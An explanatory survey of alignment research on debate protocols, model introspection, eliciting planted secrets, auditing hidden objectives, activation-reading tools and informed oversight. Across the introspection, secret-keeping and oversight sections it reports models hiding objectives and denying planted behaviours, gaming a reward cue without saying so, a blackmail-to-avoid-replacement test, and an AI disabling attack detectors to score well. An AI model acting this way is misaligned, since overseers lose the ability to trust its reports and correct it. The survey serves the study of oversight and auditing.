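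In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the judge doesn't. The judge might get this private information by looking inside either debater. No one knows where the error is, so running the dishonest debater step by step would show how it built the argument but not where the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to learn any information a model has, a goal related to what Christiano calls universality. They concluded that debate may not achieve this when the information doesn't fit into an argument short or robust enough to check.

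### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator Bob, only says how likely each claim is to be true.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
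2. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also lists a few smaller claims that together settle the current one.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol compares Bob's earlier probability with the one his new estimates imply. If they differ, Alice wins or loses in proportion to the difference, depending on whether she bet in the right direction. Whatever she wins, Bob loses.
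5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. When they reach a claim simple enough for the human judge, Alice bets once more and the judge's answer settles the bet.

In the factoring example, suppose Alice says that the number is prime and claims that ten ranges contain no factor. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0. If the factor is equally likely to be in any range, as far as either of them can tell, he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4.

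If Alice now picks a range and bets that 90% is too low, she will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1, and wrong once in ten and lose 0.9. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she splits the range into ten more, Bob can give each smaller range a 99% chance of containing no factor. He never has to find the factor, because his estimates only need to be good enough that Alice can't tell which way they are wrong.

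### The stability assumption

Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose Alice's answer is correct and her proof has ten steps, all of which must hold. Bob can give her answer a probability of 0 and each step 90%, and say that exactly one step is wrong. His estimates are again consistent. If each step has ten steps of its own, and so on for five levels, his estimate for any single step at the bottom is off by only 1 in 100,000, so Alice can win almost nothing by betting against it.

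To limit this tactic, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the larger claim must have at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If an argument has ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. If a conclusion needs support from only six of ten studies, and all ten are sound, five would have to fail to overturn it, so ρ is 2. To deny that conclusion consistently, Bob would have to be badly wrong about at least some of the studies, and Alice could bet against him on those.

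The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when Bob finally contradicts himself or the judge. But getting a useful training signal from a fragile argument then takes roughly ρ to the power of the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 32 debates when ρ is 2 and about 100,000 when ρ is 10. The argument has about 100,000 steps at the bottom, so when ρ is 10 the protocol is no better than checking steps at random.

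Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice earns at least a known minimum on average, however powerful Bob is, if her argument is stable and she can correctly answer every claim in it. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, whether or not her arguments are stable, there is a Bob who limits her average reward according to how often her answers are correct, up to a small error. Under the first result's conditions, if Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob gives the best response to it, she does best by answering almost every question correctly.

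In the proof, Bob can simulate Alice's reasoning as often as he needs, which lets him find estimates that she can't beat. He can't learn from the simulation where her argument fails, because she doesn't know that either.

### What remains unproved

The original proof of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. A version dated July 2026 corrects the error, but several gaps remain between the theorem and a working method.

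The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to build him. Each step of the construction compares his estimates with the correct answers, which nobody has, so training would have to produce him some other way. The bound on his size also grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims Alice lists at once. For ten claims, one factor in the bound is 2³⁰, or about a billion.

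The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular one. It also treats human judgment as the standard of truth, so if people consistently make the same mistake, the protocol can reward Alice for making it too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to stop debaters from hiding information in the smaller claims.

The largest gap is that no one knows how many important questions have stable arguments. If the only argument Alice can find is fragile, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct and both debaters know the answer. This is safer than accepting an obfuscated argument, but the judge still doesn't learn what the debaters know. Mathematical proofs are often fragile in this way, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a language that lets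 a computer check every step, and use probability estimates only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

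## Language models that predict, question and read other models

The judge of a debate learns only what the debaters put into their arguments. Researchers who want to find out what a language model knows can study a record of its answers, question it themselves, or read its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Experiments since 2024 have measured how much each kind of access reveals.

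### Predicting a model from its answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked in *Looking Inward* whether a model knows anything about its own behaviour that another model can't learn from examples of that behaviour. They showed a model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence, and asked what the second character of its reply would be, without letting it write out any reasoning. They then ran the model on the prompt itself to check the prediction.

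Before training, models were bad at answering questions about themselves. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 questions about itself, with the correct answers. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on six datasets that neither had seen in training.

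| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so a difference in capability doesn't fully explain the gap. More data didn't close it either. In a separate test that varied the number of examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. The gap also remained after the researchers corrected for the possibility that training had made the models more predictable. For the older GPT-3.5, the gap was only 0.8 percentage points.

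The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the examples included questions about GPT-4o itself, but the training also changed its replies to prompts outside the examples. Where a reply had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own replies matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by self-simulation, working out internally what it would say and then picking out the second character of that answer. This would explain some of the failures. For example, models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to name the main character of a story they would write, and a model probably can't compose a whole story internally before writing its first word. Models also had no special insight into whether they would change an answer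 when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own response with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

If a model always picks its likeliest next word, its reply to a given prompt is a logical fact, because the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) determine it. This fact is private from GPT-4o, which has only a record of Llama's past replies. But anyone who can run Llama can send it the prompt and be right every time, whereas Llama's own forecast is right about half the time. The experiment therefore shows that a record of behaviour omits some information, but it doesn't show that a simulator couldn't obtain it. Binder and colleagues also note that you can find out what a model would do by running it.

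### Self-knowledge or resemblance

A model may also predict itself well because it resembles itself. Your twin might guess what you'll order in a restaurant better than a stranger who has studied your past orders, even with no access to your thoughts. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that differences between two models, such as their training data, could similarly make a model better at predicting itself than the other model is.

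The study tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, it measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them more closely than they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

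Song and colleagues found that the more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, also gave no evidence that models could consult their own probabilities. These models hadn't been trained to predict themselves, so the results don't directly contradict Binder's, but they show why a fair test needs a second model that is very similar to the first.

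How private a model's information is also depends on how closely the predictor resembles the model. If Llama predicts itself well because it has Llama's weights, a copy of Llama has the same advantage, and a closely related model may have most of it. The information is then private only from predictors that have neither Llama's weights nor similar ones.

Song and colleagues later studied what models report about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), another model could infer the setting just as well from the same prompt and text. Even a correct report therefore added nothing to what a careful reader could learn from the text.

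Other experiments do find an advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models trained to answer three kinds of question about a model's internals: what a feature represents, how replacing some activations would change the output, and how removing part of the input would change it. On all three, models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. But models also explained another model's features better when that model was more like them, which fits the resemblance account.

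*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that an outsider can predict a model's behaviour better with the model's own explanation of it than with another model's. This held in every model family tested, but the comparison explanations all came from other families, so some of the advantage could again come from the explainer's resemblance to the model being explained.

The newest results are less favourable. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested twelve models on nine benchmarks. It concludes that what models say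 about themselves is generic, and finds no improvement in more capable models.

Models therefore seem to have an advantage on some narrow tasks, especially after training, but not on many others. A poor self-report doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models in training made good decisions long before they could accurately report how they made them. The accuracy of their reports then rose sharply.

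### Thoughts planted in a model

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models could report information about themselves that could not be inferred from the text. Lindsey added a pattern of numbers representing a concept directly to the models' activations. He told the models in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and that some trials would have no injection. The models sometimes detected the injection and sometimes described the concept. They rarely reported an injection when there had been none.

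In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked whether such models detect a change to their activations or only notice that something is unusual. They couldn't test Lindsey's model, which isn't available outside Anthropic, but two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, behaved much as Claude had. The researchers then added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

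Both models often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers let them answer that the prompt was responsible, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. An overseer can still learn something that isn't in the text from a model's report that something is unusual, but can't learn from it what the model is thinking about.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers calculated from its activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the model. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary ones unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

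In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others. Lindsey attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, but doesn't think these results show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes information.

### Models trained to keep a secret

To measure how well questioning works, researchers need a model whose private information they already know. They can make one by training a model to use a fact while refusing to state it.

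For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues made models with three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another followed an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, without revealing the instruction. The third gave advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, gave it the results of one method for eliciting the secret, and asked it to guess.

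The most effective methods were black-box. In prefilling, the researchers write the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. They can also have the model write the user's next message, because its training in secrecy may apply only when it speaks as the assistant. These methods revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The researchers choose the point from which the model continues, much as an extractor does when it rewinds a prover, but no theorem guarantees that they will recover the secret.

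The white-box methods read the activations. One method, the logit lens, shows which words a model would favour if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model gave hints about the word "smile" without saying it. The logit lens gave "smile" a high probability around layers 30 to 37. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that researchers can label.

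Cywiński and colleagues found that white-box methods helped the auditor, but less than prefilling did. When someone asks for the secret directly, a model can refuse without retrieving it from its weights, so the secret may not appear in the activations at any step of the refusal. The white-box methods worked better on ordinary questions that the model needed its secret to answer.

Neither approach worked well when the auditor asked directly for the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the word in English, and prefilling worked notably better when the researchers also asked for it in another language.

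The way researchers train a model to hold a secret can make the secret artificially easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on small datasets about the secret. This biased the models' activations towards it, so white-box methods performed unrealistically well on the secret word. The researchers corrected this by mixing in ten times as many examples of unrelated conversation.

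A hidden objective can be harder to find than a hidden word, because the auditor may not know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that rate answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and they all found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. Because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, the comparison doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

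*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. None of the models admits to its planted behaviour when asked directly. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write many different prompts for the model being tested. These tools are black-box, so the failure of Marks's fourth team doesn't mean that questioning must fail.

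Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. Training the models better not to confess made auditing harder still. An auditing method's success rate therefore partly measures how well someone hid the secret.

### Turning activations into sentences

Some tools describe activations in ordinary language. Researchers tried early versions in 2024, mostly on narrow tasks, and have built more general ones since late 2025. One such tool, an activation oracle, is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made oracles by further training copies of the models they wanted to read. The roughly one million training examples included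 questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a set of activations.

The oracles' training data included no activations from models with planted secrets, but the oracles still outperformed earlier white-box methods on Cywiński's secret-keeping models. They found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of those methods, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Prefilling did better on the encoded instruction, at over 90%.

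Another test used models trained on facts about 100 invented people. The oracle saw only the activations from a sentence giving a person's name and had to state a fact about them, such as their favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. But when the open models were asked an open-ended question, they answered correctly more than 80% of the time. Asking a model may be much easier than reading its activations if it isn't hiding anything.

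That figure also overstates the open models' knowledge, since they did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions to require a yes or no. The activations may not have contained the facts in a form that any tool could read reliably.

Oracles often guess wrong, and they tend to answer even with little evidence because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. A correct answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. The researchers already have the text, so such an answer would reveal no private information.

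In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to recreate the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated activation is close to the original, so the researchers don't need to know in advance what the activation means. The recreated activations account for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

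In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool for a simple sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer itself while reading the question. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, led to the same explanation.

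The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named as a source a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about names or quotations. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby points in a text. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning.

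A description can be false even when it allows a model's activations to be reconstructed accurately. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started a smaller pair of models on deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, the pair reconstructed activations almost as accurately as pairs that had started with plausible descriptions, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in their own descriptions, which worked nearly as well after being paraphrased or translated into French. This suggests that the words' ordinary meaning carries the information, but the descriptions could still be wrong about what the model is thinking.

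Editing a description of a model's activations gives stronger evidence. In one test, the prompt told Claude that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention which number to choose, so the description probably captured something Claude was using to decide.

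Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave their tool to automated auditors investigating the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. Auditors with the tool found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data. This suggests that reading a model's activations can partly replace access to its training data, at least for a planted objective.

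### Knowledge that nobody planted

Researchers who plant a secret in a model know the right answer, so they can count a method's mistakes. But planted secrets are usually small, and the auditor often knows roughly what to look for. Most of what a model knows comes from long training on huge amounts of text and may be spread across many parts of the network.

In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected replies to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such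 experiments, cost about one or two dollars in computing.

They then asked whether reading activations would help Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. They tried activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. None improved on reading the conversation alone, even though such tools had helped to uncover planted secrets.

The difference may be in what the tools have to find. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. The causes of Gemma's mistake were easy to see, but the researchers needed to know how they led to the mistake. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature being edited and the behaviour, but the descriptions from the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

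Karvonen and colleagues didn't let Claude run the edited prompts or alter the activations, because that would have given away, or nearly given away, the answer. Someone who can run a model on new prompts may therefore learn more about why it behaves as it does than someone who can read its activations but can't experiment. Better tools, or tools that also read the weights, might change this.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor some political topics. Qwen3 models, for instance, often give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. They evidently learned the facts in ordinary training and learned to suppress them in later training.

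The researchers had another model generate 960 questions and chose 90 for the test from those that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately. They also collected more than 1,500 facts that belonged in the answers. Over ten replies to each question, one Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. That training contained nothing about the censored topics, so the additional facts must already have been stored in the model.

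Writing the start of the assistant's reply also helped, as did filling the prompt with earlier questions and truthful answers. Two black-box methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But having the model write the user's next message made the answers less honest here, although it had revealed planted secrets more than 90% of the time in two of Cywiński's tests. Sparse autoencoders gave little useful information, and no method removed every falsehood.

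When the researchers showed one of the censored models its own answer in a separate conversation, as if another model had written it, the model could classify the answer as true or false almost as accurately as an uncensored model could. Asking the model directly to confess was less reliable.

Even in this case, the researchers could check the model's answers against facts they had obtained elsewhere, but they can't do this for a model's private beliefs about its own situation, such as whether it thinks it is being tested. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. It didn't, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the descriptions from Fraser-Taliente's tool suggested that it thought the situation was artificial.

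Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't directly observe whether Claude believed it was being tested, so they varied conditions that should affect that belief. They compared tests with real use, made some of the tests more realistic, and altered activations in ways that should make the model more or less suspicious. Each time, the share of conversations in which the tool detected suspicion moved in the expected direction, even where Claude had said almost nothing about being tested. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. These results are good evidence that the tool detects something related to the belief, but they can't be used to calculate how often it is wrong about a single conversation, because nobody knows what Claude believed in any of them.

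## Overseers who need to know what the AI knows

An overseer wants original paintings and scores an AI's work out of ten. The AI learns to produce whatever scores well. It submits a close copy of an obscure painting from its training data. The overseer is a better judge of art than the AI but has never seen the painting it copied, and gives the copy a nine. Because a clumsy but original painting would have got a six, the AI learns to copy.

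Paul Christiano uses the example of an AI making original art to introduce the problem of informed oversight, which is how to give an overseer the knowledge the AI had when it chose an action. The overseer can check which other paintings the AI consulted if it looks them up in a separate memory, but not if it has memorised them in its weights.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent that scores a weaker agent's actions. The scores estimate how good each action is, and they encourage the weaker agent to do its best only if it can't predict their errors. Even the stronger agent may make predictable errors, because the weaker agent may have thought of something the stronger one didn't. In one example, the weaker agent solves a Sudoku and submits only some of the digits. The stronger agent can find solutions of its own, but most of them disagree with the submitted digits, so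 it can't tell whether those digits belong to any solution.

The agent could settle the matter by showing its full solution, but not if the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A comment under the article points out that a hidden message may itself be a short proof that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. An overseer that can't find the messages has to give both kinds of picture the same score, so it needs someone with a reason to reveal them, such as the opponent in a debate.

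Readers asked why an overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it doesn't understand. One answer was that many useful actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an AI that avoided them all would lose out to less cautious rivals. It is also unclear which actions the rule would forbid, since every action has some consequences the overseer foresees and others it doesn't.

Scoring actions by their visible results is also risky. In a later example from Christiano, an AI defends a computer system and gets a high reward whenever there is no sign of an attack. It can earn this reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have detected them.

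### Data that the overseer can see but not read

An overseer may not know a fact because it lacks the instrument needed to observe it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that the planet existed, but nobody had knowingly seen it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. The calculated position was off by one degree. Anyone with a similar telescope could then have checked.

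Better instruments don't always help. In another of their examples, a drone navigates with a camera and a laser scanner, which measures the distance to many points around it. A human receives the same data directly from both sensors but can't interpret the laser data, which is a long list of points in space. The drone may know much more about the shape and distance of nearby objects, because it has learned a better model of how objects produce such readings.

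An overseer with access to the AI's training data might still not know what the AI knows. Training adjusts a network's weights over a huge number of examples, and the network keeps whatever patterns improved its performance. The overseer can look through the same examples, but it might not find the same patterns.

### What it means to be better informed

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to define an overseer that is better informed than the computation it oversees. The overseer is a question-answering system, A, and the computation, C, could be anything from a chess program to the training of a neural network. No fixed system can be better informed than every possible computation, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with its task and writes A[C] for the version that oversees C. Ideally, A[C] needs only slightly more computing power than C. In the practical version,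 A[C] can also inspect C. For example, it might be a debate whose participants can see a network's weights and activations throughout training. Christiano calls a system that is better informed than any computation it oversees "ascription universal", because the definition depends on ascribing beliefs to C.

You find out what A[C] believes by asking it. Asking is a poor test of a liar's beliefs, but it is suitable here because an overseer's knowledge is useful only if the overseer reports it. C may not answer questions at all, so you have to work out its beliefs by interpreting what it does. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, you can say that the program knows it is prime. A chess program's moves show which positions it considers good if you assume it is trying to win, or what it expects a human to play if you assume it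 is imitating one.

Christiano requires A[C] to be better informed than C under every reasonable interpretation, and doesn't choose between them. An interpretation is unreasonable if most of the work of finding the answer happens in the interpretation rather than in the program. A program that answers "yes" to everything gives the right answer when you ask whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to say the program knows the theorem.

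"Better informed" also needs a definition. It can't mean being closer to the truth on every question, because even a true fact can move an estimate the wrong way. When a healthy patient gets a false positive on a medical test, the doctor learns something true (the test was positive) and becomes less accurate about the patient. Christiano therefore asks whose estimates someone would trust. Take the developers who have to decide whether to rely on A[C]. For them, A[C] is better informed than C if

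E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)].

Here X is any quantity with a limited range, such as one that is 1 if a bridge collapses and 0 if it doesn't. E¹[X] is A[C]'s estimate of X, E² is the set of estimates ascribed to C, and E without a number is the developers' own expectation. Φ is any simple fact about the two sets of estimates. Whatever the developers learn about those estimates, their own estimate of X must equal the estimate they expect A[C] to have.

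Suppose C has designed a bridge. The developers learn that A[C] estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, while the best reading of C's internal workings implies 20%. If the condition holds, the developers' own estimate stays at 1%. If the 20% would make them raise it, they suspect that C knows something A[C] doesn't, and the condition fails.

This makes Taylor's screening-off argument a requirement, since A[C]'s estimate must screen off C's. The requirement is also stricter than screening off, because the developers must adopt A[C]'s estimate even where it differs from their own.

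An overseer that met this condition would know which painting the AI copied, because the AI knows, and would give the copy a low score. More generally, suppose the overseer scores each action by estimating its value, and the AI picks the action with the highest score. Developers who trust the overseer's estimates over anything the AI knows must then expect that action to be the best of those the AI considered.

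Christiano also hopes to use such an overseer against malign programs inside prediction algorithms. If a program's inhabitants plan to deceive its users, that plan is among the beliefs that can be ascribed to the program, so the overseer would know about it and could discard the program.

### Why C is not expected to trick the overseer

A reader asked how C might try to trick A[C], and why the condition implies that C won't succeed. The reply gave an example in which C proposes a computer design with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that would let an attacker take control. If the backdoor is going to work, A[C] will know about it and can reject the design, so C's proposal can't manipulate A[C].

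C might instead exploit a flaw in A[C]'s reasoning, such as too much optimism about certain projects. The reply was that A[C] would also know about the flaw, so if it kept reasoning that way, it would in some sense endorse doing so. This reply is less convincing, since people often act on biases they know they have.

The condition doesn't guarantee that C will fail. C could act on an assumption that A[C] considers silly, and the assumption could turn out to be right. But the developers have no reason to expect this. If C is plotting something and A[C] sees no danger, the plotting gives the developers no further evidence that anything bad will happen.

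A search through many computations could still find a lucky one. Christiano addresses this by applying the condition to the whole search, not only to the computation it selects.

### From the rules of poker to methods that simply work

To see how hard the condition is to meet, Christiano considers computations that search for a program that correctly answers past questions, then run that program on new ones. In the easiest case, the program reasons in explicit steps from premises such as the rules of poker or "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer with the same past data can follow the steps and check how well the premises predict that data.

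Suppose one premise is that Bob twitches in 60% of his bluffs, and the alternative is that he twitches in 20% of them, the same rate as when he isn't bluffing. Each bluff with a twitch triples the odds for the premise, and each bluff without one halves them. If Bob twitched in six of ten recorded bluffs, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁶/2⁴, or about 46. Once the overseer believes the premises, it can follow the program's reasoning on a new question and reach the same conclusions.

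The task is harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The overseer can confirm that the simulation makes good predictions, but the simulation contains only the positions and movements of atoms. To know whether Bob is lying, the overseer needs a translation from atoms into facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding this translation won't be much harder than finding the simulation, because the simulation could only have done well on questions about people if it already contained part of the connection between atoms and people.

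In Christiano's third example, a program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table, a method that works although no human would think that way. Each row and column stands for a statement about the world, and each entry stands for the probability that its row's and column's statements are both true. The entries have to satisfy constraints. For example, if statements 1 and 2 together imply statement 3, the probability of 1 and 2 can't be higher than that of 1 and 3. From all the tables that satisfy the constraints, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries. It then reads its forecast from the top left corner.

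If the forecasts are good, the other entries probably also contain accurate beliefs about the world. The overseer can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but it is much harder to find out which statements the rows stand for and whether to trust the rest of the table. There is a theoretical argument that such a table should tend to be accurate, but Christiano doesn't want the overseer to depend on it, because it could be much harder to find than the program, and other successful methods may have no such argument.

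Christiano hopes instead that the overseer can find a translation of the rows that explains both why the table obeys its constraints and why its forecasts come true. If one explanation of both is simpler than two separate ones, a careful Bayesian should come to believe it. He calls this "pretty speculative", partly because no existing formal account of Bayesian reasoning applies to the problem.

He is more optimistic about programs that design other programs. If a program in C invents a new method and has good reasons to trust it, an overseer that already understands the program will know those reasons and can use them to understand the method. He worries most about computations that work but are opaque. Tools that read a network's activations are attempts at the translation he has in mind, but they aren't yet reliable. He also considers two practical candidates for A[C]: debates with access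 to a network's internals, and teams of people with interpretability tools. He thinks neither is plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

### Objections to the definition

One reader noticed that the condition fails if the developers know anything that A[C] doesn't, even a random number that one of them has just thought of. The reader suggested requiring only screening off, which means that once the developers know A[C]'s estimate of X, no other information about A[C]'s or C's beliefs should change their expectation of X.

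A reply showed with an abstract example that this doesn't solve the problem. For a concrete version, suppose A[C] and C both know that the north bridge is safe and the south bridge isn't. A developer doesn't know this, but she knows she will take the south bridge, which A[C] doesn't know. When she asks whether the bridge she will take is safe, A[C] says 50%. If she then learns what A[C] believes about the south bridge, her estimate that her bridge is safe falls to zero. A[C]'s answer didn't screen off its other beliefs, even though C knows nothing that A[C] doesn't.

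The definition therefore depends on who applies it. Christiano points out that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal for him unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Engineers at Google might conclude that their AI serves its users well, but a user with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano thinks a better definition would remove this dependence, probably by specifying when a belief is justified, but that this is a hard problem on which philosophers have made too little progress.

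Another commenter doubted that anyone can work out a computation's beliefs from its outputs. The commenter had shown earlier that nobody can do this for preferences in general, even by favouring simple explanations. A chess program that gives away its queen might be a bad player trying to win or a good one trying to lose. Christiano's definition doesn't require anyone to decide which reading is right, because A[C] has to be better informed under both. He also expects A[C] to meet this requirement easily under stranger readings, because they ascribe beliefs that C did no work to make accurate, so nobody would trust those beliefs over A[C]'s. But the definition relies on the word "reasonable", which Christiano admits is its biggest source of informality.

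Evan Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality*, which draws partly on points made by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, raises a different problem. Suppose an AI that is deceiving its programmers is replaced with a huge table listing the answer it would have given to every possible question. The table gives the same deceptive answers, but it contains no plan or hidden reasoning. An overseer who looks for beliefs only inside the table will find nothing wrong. Running the table step by step wouldn't help either, because the only step is looking up an answer.

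Nobody builds AI systems as giant tables, but Hubinger thinks training could have a similar result by filling a network with unsafe responses without the reasoning behind them. Christiano replied that an overseer can easily match the table itself, and should be better informed than the process that produced the table. Hubinger had already drawn the same practical lesson, that complete transparency about a finished AI may not be enough if its training remains opaque.

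In a separate discussion, a reader described how this could happen by accident. An AI might follow a line of thought unrelated to its overseer that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's scoring. Training would reinforce that line of thought because it scores well. The AI would have no plan to mislead anyone, so an overseer looking for one would find nothing. One suggested defence was to inspect earlier versions of the AI and retrain from the last one before the problem appeared. This works only if training changes the AI gradually, and the reader doubted that future methods would always do so.

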